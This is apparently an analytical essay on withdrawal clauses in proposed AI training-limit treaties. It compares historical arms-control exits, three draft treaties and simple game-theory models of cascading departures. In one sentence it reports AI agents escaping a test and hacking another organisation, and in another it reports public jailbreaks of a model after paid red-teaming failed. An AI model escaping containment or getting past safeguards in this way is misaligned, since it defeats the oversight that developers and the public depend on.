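This case is only a limited guide to AI, because inspectors had uncovered the problem before North Korea gave notice. They could take samples at a nuclear site and work out roughly what had happened there. Governments have no comparable experience of checking how much AI training a data centre has done, and no established inspectorate to send. Such bodies are common in arms control. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, reports that 63 per cent of the sampled disarmament agreements formally involve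 an intergovernmental organisation in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

If inspectors can't detect a forbidden training run, a state that wants one has little reason to announce that it is leaving. Something like this happened with biological weapons. Finke notes that no party has ever withdrawn from the 1972 convention that bans them. Yet Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted that the convention had been violated. Counts of withdrawals like Helfer's therefore leave out some of the most dangerous behaviour, because they don't include violations by states that stay in a treaty.

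### Leaving over another party's breach

The United States gave Russian cheating as its main reason for leaving the INF Treaty. The 1987 agreement banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and made its own accusations about American missile-defence launchers in Europe.

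The treaty gave each side the right to inspect the other for only thirteen years, ending in 2001. The dispute began after that, so neither government could use the treaty's inspections to settle it. NATO's members endorsed the American finding in December 2018, relying largely on intelligence that the public could not see.

When the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, it also suspended its obligations immediately, citing an alleged Russian breach. Russia suspended its own obligations too, so the notice period restrained neither state. Sixteen days after the withdrawal took effect, the United States tested a type of ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty had banned. An AI treaty could have the same weakness. If one party accuses another of secret training, it can claim the right to suspend the compute limit at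 once under the general law on treaty breach, even if the withdrawal clause requires a year's notice. Drafters could close part of this gap by requiring an independent finding before any party suspends the limit, though a state that believes its rival is cheating may not wait for one.

Much of the danger fell on European states. Missiles of this range could reach Germany or Poland from Russia but could not reach most of the United States, and neither Germany nor Poland was a party to the treaty. Russia fired a missile of the formerly banned type at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. It may well have built such weapons even without the American withdrawal, since Washington believed it was already doing so while the treaty was in force. It is therefore hard to say how much of the danger came from the withdrawal and how much from the breach.

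A breach of an AI treaty would be even harder to prove. Radar and satellites can detect a missile test, but a large training run looks from the outside much like any other heavy use of a data centre. State A might have good evidence from a spy or an intercepted message but be unable to publish it. State D would then see one government making an accusation and another denying it, and could not tell whether A was responding to a real breach or had found an excuse to leave.

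Trump also complained that China, which was not a party, was free to build the same missiles. China had a large number of them, and some American officials thought this was a better reason to leave than anything Russia had done.

### Leaving because of a state outside the treaty

The United States gave the threat from outsiders as its official reason for leaving the ABM Treaty. The 1972 treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that each would feel less need to build more missiles if its existing ones could get through. When George W. Bush announced the withdrawal in 2001, he said, as Finke quotes, that the treaty hindered efforts to protect Americans from "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". One of the states he had in mind was North Korea, which had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998.

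The treaty had a supreme-interests clause like the NPT's. Helfer's 2005 article cites the lawyer Abram Chayes, who pointed out that the clause let the departing state decide every question, including whether the events were extraordinary and whether they threatened its supreme interests. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but could not challenge it under the clause. A day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had not entered into force. The two governments had signed a much shorter agreement on nuclear warheads a few weeks earlier, so cooperation did not stop altogether.

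China had good reason to worry, although it was never a party to the treaty. Its nuclear force was far smaller than Russia's, so even a modest American missile defense could block a larger share of it. The treaty had protected China for thirty years but gave it no right to object when that protection ended. China was also building up its own missiles, so it was not simply a powerless bystander. Under an AI treaty, a state like C could likewise contribute to the danger and also lose some protection when A or B withdraws.

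The departures from the landmine treaty are the most recent case, and the closest to what Finke fears for AI. The Ottawa convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland joined it, but Russia never did. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving, and two weeks later Finland announced that it planned to leave too. All five cited the threat from Russia, which had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and used mines there extensively.

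All five withdrawing states knew when they joined the Ottawa convention that Russia was outside it, which would have seriously weakened a plea of changed circumstances. Article 20 of the convention requires much less. A state must fully explain its reasons for withdrawing, but nobody has to approve them.

Article 20 also has a safeguard that the other four treaties lack. A departing state that is engaged in an armed conflict when its six months expire remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine decided in 2025 to leave, but because it was already at war, it announced instead that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not provide for. A similar rule in an AI treaty would stop a party from leaving during a war to train a military system, but it would apply when a government was least willing to obey it.

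A threat from a state outside a treaty doesn't affect every party equally. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the mine-ban convention and criticised the departures. Complying with the convention had made a return to mines more expensive for the states that left, since Finland alone had destroyed about a million. The convention still binds its many other parties.

The harm from these withdrawals will probably be local. If Finland lays mines along its eastern border, the people most at risk are soldiers who cross it and Finnish civilians who live nearby, while Kenya is no less safe than before. The harm from a frontier AI system trained in B after a withdrawal would not be limited to B and its neighbors.

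Leaving a treaty may not protect a state from the threat that prompted it to leave. Mines can slow an invading army even if the invader has mines too. Similarly, if A leaves an AI treaty because it fears that C will use advanced AI to dominate it, training a comparable system might help A defend itself. But if A fears that C will lose control of its system, hurriedly training a second one gives A little protection and exposes D to two possible accidents instead of one.

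## Withdrawal clauses in existing and proposed AI treaties

States have left landmine and missile treaties that were in force, but no AI treaty has entered into force yet. The closest is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in 2024. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists 21 signatories as of October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives the requirement as five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications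 must come from member states.

Once the convention is in force, a party may denounce it at any time without giving a reason. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three full months have passed. If notice arrived on 10 January, the party's obligations would end on 1 May.

A government that wanted to develop frontier AI freely would rarely need to withdraw from the Council of Europe (2024) convention. The convention excludes national defence altogether, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Large training runs take place before release, so they would usually fall outside the convention. The test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July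 might be covered because the agents went on to hack another organisation, but no court has considered that argument.

Parties must also address the risks that private companies create, but they can choose whether to apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) accepts administrative and even voluntary measures for this purpose. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures. The register shows no declaration from the United States, which could still make one when it ratifies.

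A party can amend its declaration at any time, and the convention sets no notice period. A party could therefore replace binding rules for its developers with a voluntary code, as long as the code still addressed the risks. State D, which cannot build frontier AI, could lose more from such an amendment than from a denunciation, even though the amending party would remain in the treaty.

### Three drafts that would limit training

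The proposals for a limit on training come from researchers, and they differ sharply on what a departing state must do. The earliest of the three compared here is Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Some of its principles come from the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another private blueprint of 2023, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. The draft treaty would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification.

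The most detailed draft comes from MIRI, a Californian research group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. It would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a hundredth of the limit in the earlier example and about a quarter of what they estimate went into R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

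Finke recommends terms for such an agreement without drafting a full text.

| Draft | Duration | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Duties on leaving | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No end date | Supreme interests, with a statement of the events | 6 months | None | Ordinary non-party |
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 12 months | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, under supervision | Non-party, still exposed to action by the parties |
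| Finke | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | Extraordinary events | 4 months | None proposed | Not specified |

Miotti's withdrawal clause closely follows the NPT's but requires longer notice. A state that withdraws keeps all its chips. The treaty would have required that state to ban possession of systems above the cap, so it should have none when it leaves, but it could train one very quickly. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours.

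Miotti's withdrawal clause is better for outsiders in one small respect, because notice goes to the UN Secretary-General as depositary, the official who keeps a treaty's records. The Vienna Convention requires a depositary to pass such notices on to every state entitled to join. Miotti's treaty is open to all states, so those outside it would get six months' formal warning. In the MIRI draft, notice goes to the treaty's own inspectorate. Article XV doesn't require anyone to inform non-parties, nor does it require the departing state to give its reasons.

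### Leaving under MIRI's Article XV

Article XV begins conventionally, giving the treaty no end date and including a supreme-interests clause. A withdrawing party must give twelve months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate.

The departing state has unusual obligations during those twelve months. It must help the inspectorate certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. Training includes post-training, the further training of an existing model. The state must also move every "covered chip cluster" out of its territory to a place that the treaty's Executive Council approves, or make the chips permanently inoperable. The same applies to equipment for making advanced chips. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

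The size of that exemption fits the training limit fairly well. Sixteen H100s running continuously at full speed would take almost two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a state that kept one such set could not quickly train anything the treaty prohibits.

After the year is up, the state is no longer a party but remains exposed to the "protective actions" in Article XII, which range from sabotage by cyberattack to military strikes on AI hardware. According to the notes on Article XV, the arrangement means that a state that leaves gives up, in the eyes of the parties, its right to AI infrastructure. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond the withdrawal provisions they readily found in past treaties. They also concede that barriers to leaving are "challenging" in practice, because North Korea left the NPT despite the sanctions that followed.

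Other articles limit what a state could hold when it gives notice. The Executive Council may cap yearly chip production to prevent a party from stockpiling chips and then leaving. The draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties, but not for sales of chip-making equipment. This is because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, whereas a state that joined, acquired a chip industry and then left could supply itself for much longer.

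The revised draft also gives the leading powers more control over withdrawal. In an earlier version, *Article XV* from If Anyone Builds It, an international agency would have supervised the removal of chips and approved their destination. In the revision, the members of the Executive Council share the supervision, and the council approves the destination. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so those two governments would decide where the chips went if a smaller party such as Norway wanted to leave.

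The council's members could also change the treaty without Norway's consent, because amendments take effect once they agree among themselves. A small state can normally protect itself from such unwelcome changes by withdrawing, but if Norway withdrew, it would lose its large AI clusters, including those it used only to run existing services.

If the United States or China withdrew, it would keep its seat on the council throughout the notice period. A challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, requires the council's consensus, so the departing state could block inspections of its own sites unless another rule excluded it from the decision. An AI treaty that relies on supervising a state's departure needs such a rule.

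Article XV also has no rule for what happens if the twelve months end before the inspectorate has certified anything. On the most natural reading, the withdrawal takes effect anyway, and the state leaves in breach of its duty to cooperate. Drafters could delay the withdrawal until certification, much as the Ottawa landmine convention delays a state's withdrawal until any war it is fighting is over. But this would let the council keep a state in the treaty indefinitely by refusing to certify, and a great power would be unlikely to accept that when joining.

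### Finke's five-year term

Finke expects many parties to want a way out and tries to give them one other than withdrawal. His agreement would impose a compute limit from the first day and last for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose "relaxation conditions", tests that must be met before the limit rises. These conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

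He borrows the idea from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and agreed on binding cuts two years later. Because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion, he would set the restrictions first and leave only the rules for loosening them until later.

The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and would be hard to write. One candidate is a test in which paid testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Finke describes a system from which no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions in 3,000 hours. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that wanted to resume training could have cited the first result, and more cautious ones the second.

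This gives every party a second way out. A government that wants to escape the limit can refuse to approve any conditions and then refuse an extension, and the agreement ends for everybody after five years. This route requires neither extraordinary events nor notice. Finke suggests that a designated subset of parties could approve the conditions if unanimity looked too difficult, which would weaken a single holdout's power to block them. He also warns that developers confident of expiry would spend the final years preparing to train, and that companies would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. D would at least know when its protection might end.

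A fixed term still has an advantage over MIRI's unlimited one. If a party to the MIRI agreement came to believe that AI had become safe to develop, it could ask the Executive Council for an amendment, but its only other option would be to withdraw and surrender its chips. Under Finke's version, a decision would already be scheduled, so the party would have more reason to wait.

Finke also includes a right to withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events occur. He rates such clauses low on accuracy, meaning that a state's decision to leave is weak evidence of whether AI has become safe, but high on protecting sovereignty. He would drop the clause if no one outside the treaty could build frontier AI.

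That exception is less safe than it looks, because the number of capable states can change within five years. D might rent chips abroad, or a new training method might reduce the computation it needs. Parties without a withdrawal clause would then have to rely on the general law of treaties, which would probably hold them to the agreement. A conditional clause would fit Finke's reasoning better. It could allow withdrawal only after an independent body found that a non-party was preparing a training run near the limit. Until then, the parties could not use a right to withdraw as leverage in negotiations.

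### Where four months comes from

Finke bases the notice period on the threat that a non-party once far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The parties should be able to withdraw before it catches up. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre, which draws about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, allows 12 months for construction. The fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four months, and Finke uses this shorter time.

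The calculation depends on how high the limit is. Finke assumes one roughly equal to what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. Under the 10²⁶ limit in the earlier example, C could reach the limit in 116 days with 10,000 chips, which draw roughly 15 megawatts and would fit in a far smaller building. Under the 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI and Miotti drafts, C could reach it in the same time with 100 chips. These could go in an existing server room, so the parties could learn almost nothing from data-centre construction times about how long they had.

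By Finke's reasoning, a low limit would therefore require an even shorter notice period, perhaps a few weeks, which would leave the other parties and D hardly any time to respond. The parties could safely allow a longer period if they could track chips well enough to see C's preparations early, but Finke acknowledges that his figure assumes they cannot.

### One departure under both designs

Suppose B has 100,000 chips, the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, and B gives notice on 1 January 2030.

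Under Article XV, inspectors would spend 2030 listing B's clusters and watching B ship them abroad or destroy them. B would leave on 1 January 2031 with no large cluster. To train again, it would need new chips, which the remaining parties would normally refuse to sell it.

Under Finke's terms, B would be free on 1 May 2030 and would still have all its chips. It could complete a run ten times larger than the limit by 25 August, more than four months before its withdrawal under Article XV would even have taken effect. (Real training runs more slowly than the chips' peak speed, so a few months' delay is likely, but it would apply to every date here.)

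MIRI's one-year notice period is useful only if B cooperates. If B sent the inspectors home on 2 January and began training at once, it could finish the same run on 28 April. The other parties would have less than four months to stop it, whatever notice period the treaty required. They would at least have clear evidence of a breach from the first day, whereas a secret run would give them no warning.

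Suppose instead that B stays in the treaty and the threat comes from C, which gets 10,000 chips and starts building on 1 January. A detects this immediately and gives notice of withdrawal the same day. On Finke's terms, both are ready to train on 1 May. C needs until 25 August to complete a training run at the limit. A already has systems trained at that level and can start a larger run, so it stays ahead. It would probably stay ahead even if it discovered C's building site two months late.

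A would gain nothing by leaving under Article XV. It would spend 2030 handing over its chips while C trained, and would end the year outside the treaty and unable to compete. A's only sensible option would be to stay in and help the other parties stop C.

MIRI's twelve-month notice period gives the other parties time to dismantle what a departing state owns, while Finke's four-month period lets parties keep their lead over an outsider. In Finke's version, if C decides to build, A can become free to build too, which exposes D to two developers. Article XV keeps A bound, but D is safer only if the parties stop C. If they use force, D might face a war in its region.

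### Why a departing state would surrender its chips

Article XV allows a state to withdraw only when it believes that its supreme interests are in jeopardy, but then requires it to give up chips that could decide whether it can protect those interests. A state that withdraws because it thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage will want its chips more than ever. It would probably keep them and accept the accusation of breach.

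The clause makes more sense for states that want to leave for other reasons. A government might find inspections intrusive, restrictions on research might be unpopular, or a new ruling party might dislike international bodies. If the state has no plan to build frontier AI, it could hand over its large clusters in exchange for being left alone. It would still lose a lot, because the clause also covers clusters that only run existing models. Hospitals and banks that depended on those models would have to buy the service from abroad. Scher and colleagues would let non-parties rent monitored chips in member countries, though they suggest that parties could withdraw this access too.

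The requirement covering chip-making equipment would be even harder to carry out. The paper notes that some of the same processes also make smartphone chips. A party with a large chip industry would have one year to dismantle plants that supply phone makers worldwide. The other parties, which buy those chips, might not want the clause enforced.

The surrender clause is best understood as a deterrent, since few states would ever carry it out. A party knows in advance that leaving means losing its AI industry, whether through its own actions or someone else's. The deterrent is strong against a small state with few chips but weak against the United States or China, whose departure would matter most. The clause could also backfire, because a party that expects to lose its chips by giving notice has a reason to train AI in secret, or to accuse another party of cheating and suspend its obligations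 under the general law of treaties. Finke similarly argues that an agreement which leaves states too little sovereignty makes violations more likely.

### What inspectors could not take away

Even a state that complied fully would keep a good deal. A model's weights are a computer file, and a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Inspectors could watch B delete its copies but could never confirm that no others existed.

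B could also still use such a file. The MIRI draft leaves sets of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280 gigabytes, enough to hold and run a trillion-parameter model. They could serve only a small number of users, but that might be enough for one team of hackers or weapons designers.

The danger of a state withdrawing depends on what models exist when the treaty begins. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, but models have improved since then. They also expected monitoring to get harder the longer governments waited. If a treaty began in 2030, a state that left it would have copies of whatever models developers had trained by then.

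Knowledge is even harder to surrender. The MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods, but B's scientists would remember the existing ones. If one of them found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, B's 16 chips could do the equivalent of a 10²⁴ run in about ten weeks instead of two years. B could also hire foreign researchers after withdrawing, and the treaty could not oblige it to send its own researchers away.

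Surrendering chips would still matter, because weights and expertise are far more useful with 100,000 chips than with 16, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. B would need years to build a rival industry, which would be difficult to hide. Taking away B's hardware would substantially delay a large training run, but would do little about systems B had already copied.

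### Shared shut-off

If a departing state is unlikely to hand over its chips, the other parties might want a way to disable them from outside. The notes on Article XV mention two methods, but the draft includes neither, and the notes describe it as sticking to "minimal deterrence". In the first, American and Chinese officials would install switches inside each other's large clusters so that either government could permanently shut down the other's chips. In the second, every new AI chip would contain a lock that needed regular approval from several parties. If a state left, the others would stop giving approval and its chips would stop working.

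Licences have a practical advantage over a switch, which works only if the command reaches it. B could cut the cable or remove the device before announcing its departure. A chip that needs regular approval stops when the approvals stop, so B would gain nothing by disconnecting it.

The licences would have to be short. If each lasted 30 days, B could use its 100,000 chips for up to 30 days after the last renewal and complete a run of about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over the 10²⁶ limit. To keep B below the limit, the licences would have to expire within about eleven days. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to expire in less than three hours, and a brief failure of the approval system could then stop chips worldwide.

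Licensing would also take years to cover most chips, because it applies only to new ones. Parties would have to retrofit, monitor or retire those already in use. During that time, a state planning to leave could try to keep its older chips.

The parties must also decide who holds the keys. If any one party can stop another's chips, A could threaten B's hospitals and banks during a trade dispute. If a majority must agree, B's allies could keep its chips running after it left. An attacker who stole the keys could cause more damage than either of these outcomes. A mistaken shut-off would be less dangerous if it were temporary, but a temporary shut-off would also let B use its chips again later. The parties could reduce some of these dangers by allowing a shut-off only after an independent finding, but B might finish its training run while they waited for one.

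In 2026, remote controls on chips do not appear ready for a treaty to depend on. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass such controls. They conclude that until better technology matured, inspectors would have to be on site continuously or the chips would have to be switched off. This is hard to reconcile with their remark elsewhere that further barriers to withdrawal might need only "a little technological investment". Finke, writing in 2026, hopes that states will build shared controls but assumes throughout that they cannot halt each other's training.

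Securing the chips is unusually hard because the likely attacker is their owner. B would have the chips in its own buildings, and its best engineers could spend months taking some of them apart before it gave notice of withdrawal. A lock that stops ordinary thieves might not withstand that. But B would have to break the locks on tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier system, so a lock that was hard to remove from each chip could still cause a useful delay.

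The MIRI draft allows for remote chip shut-offs, although Article XV does not require them. Article VII lists remote deactivation among the possible verification methods, so the Executive Council could disable chips if nobody could verify compliance. The parties could introduce a shut-off through the inspection rules before any state announces that it is leaving.

### Chips in third countries

The notes on Article XV describe another option that needs no new chip technology. Parties could put their most important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. The owner could still use the chips over a network, but the host government would have authority over the buildings, power supply and guards.

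This would solve part of the problem with Article XV, because B would not have to surrender anything just when it most wanted to keep it. But the United States and China seem unlikely to agree. Each would be placing a large part of its economy within reach of a foreign government, and neither would willingly send military computing abroad. They might accept the arrangement for a few of the largest commercial clusters, which would leave B with a smaller reserve at home.

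The choice of host would matter because a country next to B could come under military pressure to release the chips, and one that depended on B for trade might overlook their removal. A host could also take the chips for itself. If D, which has no means of building frontier AI, agreed to host 100,000 of them, it would physically possess a world-class cluster, and the other parties would need inspectors there as well. Hosting could give D influence over B's departure, but it would also give B a reason to threaten D. If D stayed outside the treaty, it would have no duty to seize the chips unless it had expressly accepted one in writing.

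## Why one departure can lead others to leave

A withdrawal clause sets terms for the state that leaves, but a departure also changes the other parties' incentives to stay. A government that accepted a compute limit because its rivals had accepted it may reconsider once one of them resumes training. Finke suggests studying AI treaties by treating the main states as rational actors with their own beliefs about risks, benefits and who would reach a given AI capability first, though his discussion is qualitative. A very small model of this kind, with invented numbers, can illustrate how one departure leads to others.

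Suppose four states, W, X, Y and Z, can build frontier AI and have joined a treaty that forbids it. D, as before, cannot build it. Each state that develops frontier AI adds a probability p of a catastrophe that would cost every state an amount L. Let p be 1 per cent and L be 300, so that each developing state adds an expected loss of pL = 3 to every state, including itself and D. (Adding up the probabilities is a simplification, but four independent risks of 1 per cent combine to 3.94 per cent, which is close to 4.)

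A state gains g by developing. If it abstains, it falls behind and loses 1 for each rival that develops. If k rivals are already developing, a party that stays in the treaty loses k from falling behind and 3k from the risk those rivals create. A party that leaves gains g but loses 3(k + 1) from risk, because it is now developing too. Leaving is therefore better when g + k is greater than 3.

| State | g | Rivals already developing (k) | g + k | Expected loss to D once this state leaves |
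|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 |
| X | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Y | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Z | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 12 |

W leaves first because its g of 3.5 is already above 3. With one rival developing, X's total rises from 2.5 to 3.5, so it leaves too. X's departure leads Y to leave, and then Z, which had almost nothing to gain from frontier AI. If W had stayed, all four would have stayed. D ends up with an expected loss of 12 and no gain.

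If only W leaves, it is better off by just 0.5. Once the others follow, W has a gain of 3.5 and an expected loss of 12, so it is 8.5 worse off than if everyone had stayed. W would therefore stay if it expected them to follow. It would leave only if it thought they were bluffing, or expected to gain a decisive lead before they caught up.

A notice period could help to correct that mistake. If X, Y and Z gave notice within days of W, then W would learn that they also planned to leave before its own withdrawal took effect, while the general law of treaties still let it revoke its notice. This is a reason to make the notice period long enough for the other governments to decide whether to leave, apart from the time they need to prepare.

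The five states that decided to leave the landmine convention in 2025 did so within weeks of one another, but all were responding to Russia. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence that one departure causes the next.

### The size of the penalty, and who believes in the risk

A penalty just above 0.5 on W for leaving would keep all four states in the agreement. W would then lose slightly by leaving, and the other three do not want to leave while W stays. If W left anyway, a penalty of the same size on X would prevent further departures and keep D's expected loss at 3 instead of 12.

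The other parties could also pay W to stay. They can afford to, because each of them would lose 4 from W's departure alone (3 from the risk and 1 from falling behind). But nobody can observe g directly, so if W received a payment, X would have a reason to claim that it was just as tempted to leave.

A penalty deters W only if W believes that the others will impose it. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The same doubt applies here, since sanctions on a large economy also hurt the states that impose them, and they start only after W has left.

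Disagreement about the risk makes the agreement much harder to maintain. Suppose W believes that p is half as large, and so puts its own expected loss from developing at 1.5. Leaving then looks better than staying by 2, and the penalty needed to keep W in is four times as large. If only X believes this instead, it leaves even if the others stay, because its g of 2.5 is greater than its expected loss of 1.5. A penalty of 0.6 on W would have maintained the agreement without this disagreement, but it fails once X leaves, because W then has a rival to keep up with and would need a penalty above 1.5. If only Z believes the risk is half as large, nothing changes while the others stay, because its expected loss is still larger than its small gain.

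A government that underestimates the danger to D does not reduce it. The treaty's survival depends on the most optimistic of the states strongly tempted to leave, so having more of these states makes a mistake more likely. If each of four such states independently had a 10 per cent chance of badly underestimating the risk, the chance that at least one would do so would be 34 per cent.

Estimates of AI risk often differ by a factor of two. Scher and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, a range that spans more than a factor of two. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Finke assumes that the parties to his agreement would take AI risk about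 as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. That is reasonable at signing, since states that did not share the concern would be unlikely to negotiate, but the assumption is less safe after a change of government. In the model, persuading W that p is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent has as much effect as a penalty of 1.5, so parties should want a shared assessment of the risk that each of them trusts.

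### Self-enforcing agreements

Economists have long studied how many states will stay in an environmental treaty that no outside authority can enforce. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models, one in which states decide whether to take part and one in which they interact repeatedly. In both, such agreements can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

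A paper from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) works through one of Barrett's examples with numbers. Ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each gains 10 for every unit of pollution that any country removes, and pays q²/8 to remove q units. A country acting alone removes 40 units, because beyond that point another unit costs it more than 10. Members of an agreement also count one another's gains, so each removes 40 units times the number of members, while each country outside the agreement still removes 40.

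| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

If four countries have joined, each gets 5,600. A country that left would get 6,200 while the other three stayed in, so it leaves. If three have joined, each gets 4,600 and would get the same by leaving, so the agreement can hold at three. It then captures only about 12 per cent of the gain that all ten countries could make together. When a country leaves, the remaining members remove less pollution, but this harms the departing country too little to keep it in.

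The limit of three is specific to this example. With other cost and benefit functions, the stable number ranges from none to all ten, but the paper finds that an agreement among many countries is stable only when cooperation would achieve little anyway. Larger agreements survive if countries interact repeatedly and can punish each other harshly. In one of the FAO paper's examples, up to 67 countries could sustain full cooperation. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* finds that trade between the countries can also make stable agreements significantly larger. By that paper's standard, this is good news only if the larger agreements cut total emissions more.

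W has the same motive to leave as the polluter in Barrett's example, because it takes the whole gain from developing AI and bears only its own share of the harm. But in the pollution example, a country gains more from leaving a large agreement than a small one, so each departure weakens the next country's motive, and departures stop when three members remain. In the AI model, each departure gives the next state another rival to keep up with, which strengthens its motive to leave, and departures continue until no members remain.

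The same feature makes a complete AI agreement easier to sustain than a complete environmental one. X, Y and Z do not want to leave while everyone else abstains, whereas in the pollution example all ten countries would want to leave a ten-member agreement. The number of states also matters. Barrett is pessimistic about problems that many countries share, but only a few can currently build frontier AI, although every country is exposed to it. If cheaper training let twenty states build it, it would be much more likely that at least one had a g above 3.

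### Requiring the important states to join

Drafters can use the fact that X, Y and Z want to abstain together. A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from entering into force until a set number of states, or specific named states, have ratified it. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer lists both kinds among the tools that let negotiators manage a treaty's risks.

If the AI treaty takes effect only when W, X, Y and Z have all ratified it, Z can ratify without fear of being bound while its three rivals keep developing AI. W can no longer refuse to ratify and still benefit from the others' restraint. If it refuses, there is no treaty, all four develop AI, and W's payoff is −8.5, compared with zero if all four ratify.

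A clause that only counts ratifications does not have this effect. Miotti's draft would enter into force after two ratifications. If Y and Z were the two to ratify while W and X were developing, Y would want to leave immediately and Z would follow. Sixty ratifications by states like D would not help either. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a pause by both the United States and China, without wider enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. On those estimates, the clause should name the United States and China from the start, and add any other state as soon as it comes within reach of the frontier.

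If a treaty can take effect only after certain named states ratify it, each of those states has a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has never entered into force because several of them have not ratified it. For an AI treaty, a delay of even two or three years could give developers enough time to build the systems that the treaty was meant to prevent.

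Minimum-participation clauses also normally govern only a treaty's entry into force, so later departures do not usually end it. W could therefore ratify to bring the limit into force and withdraw once X, Y and Z were bound. The drafters could instead have the treaty end if any named state leaves, much as the Washington Naval Treaty ended when Japan withdrew. W would then know that leaving would free its rivals from the limit.

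The danger is that W might leave despite the automatic-ending clause. If X, Y and Z had no right to withdraw, an ordinary treaty would still bind them after W left, and D's expected loss would be 3. The clause would release them and raise that loss to 12, so D is better off with it only if it makes W's departure less than a quarter as likely. If X, Y and Z could withdraw anyway, the clause mainly makes them leave sooner than they would have.

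### What happens once states are racing

The departure model assumes that every state developing AI adds the same risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) suggests that developers in a race may take fewer precautions as their number grows, so this assumption may be wrong.

In one model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

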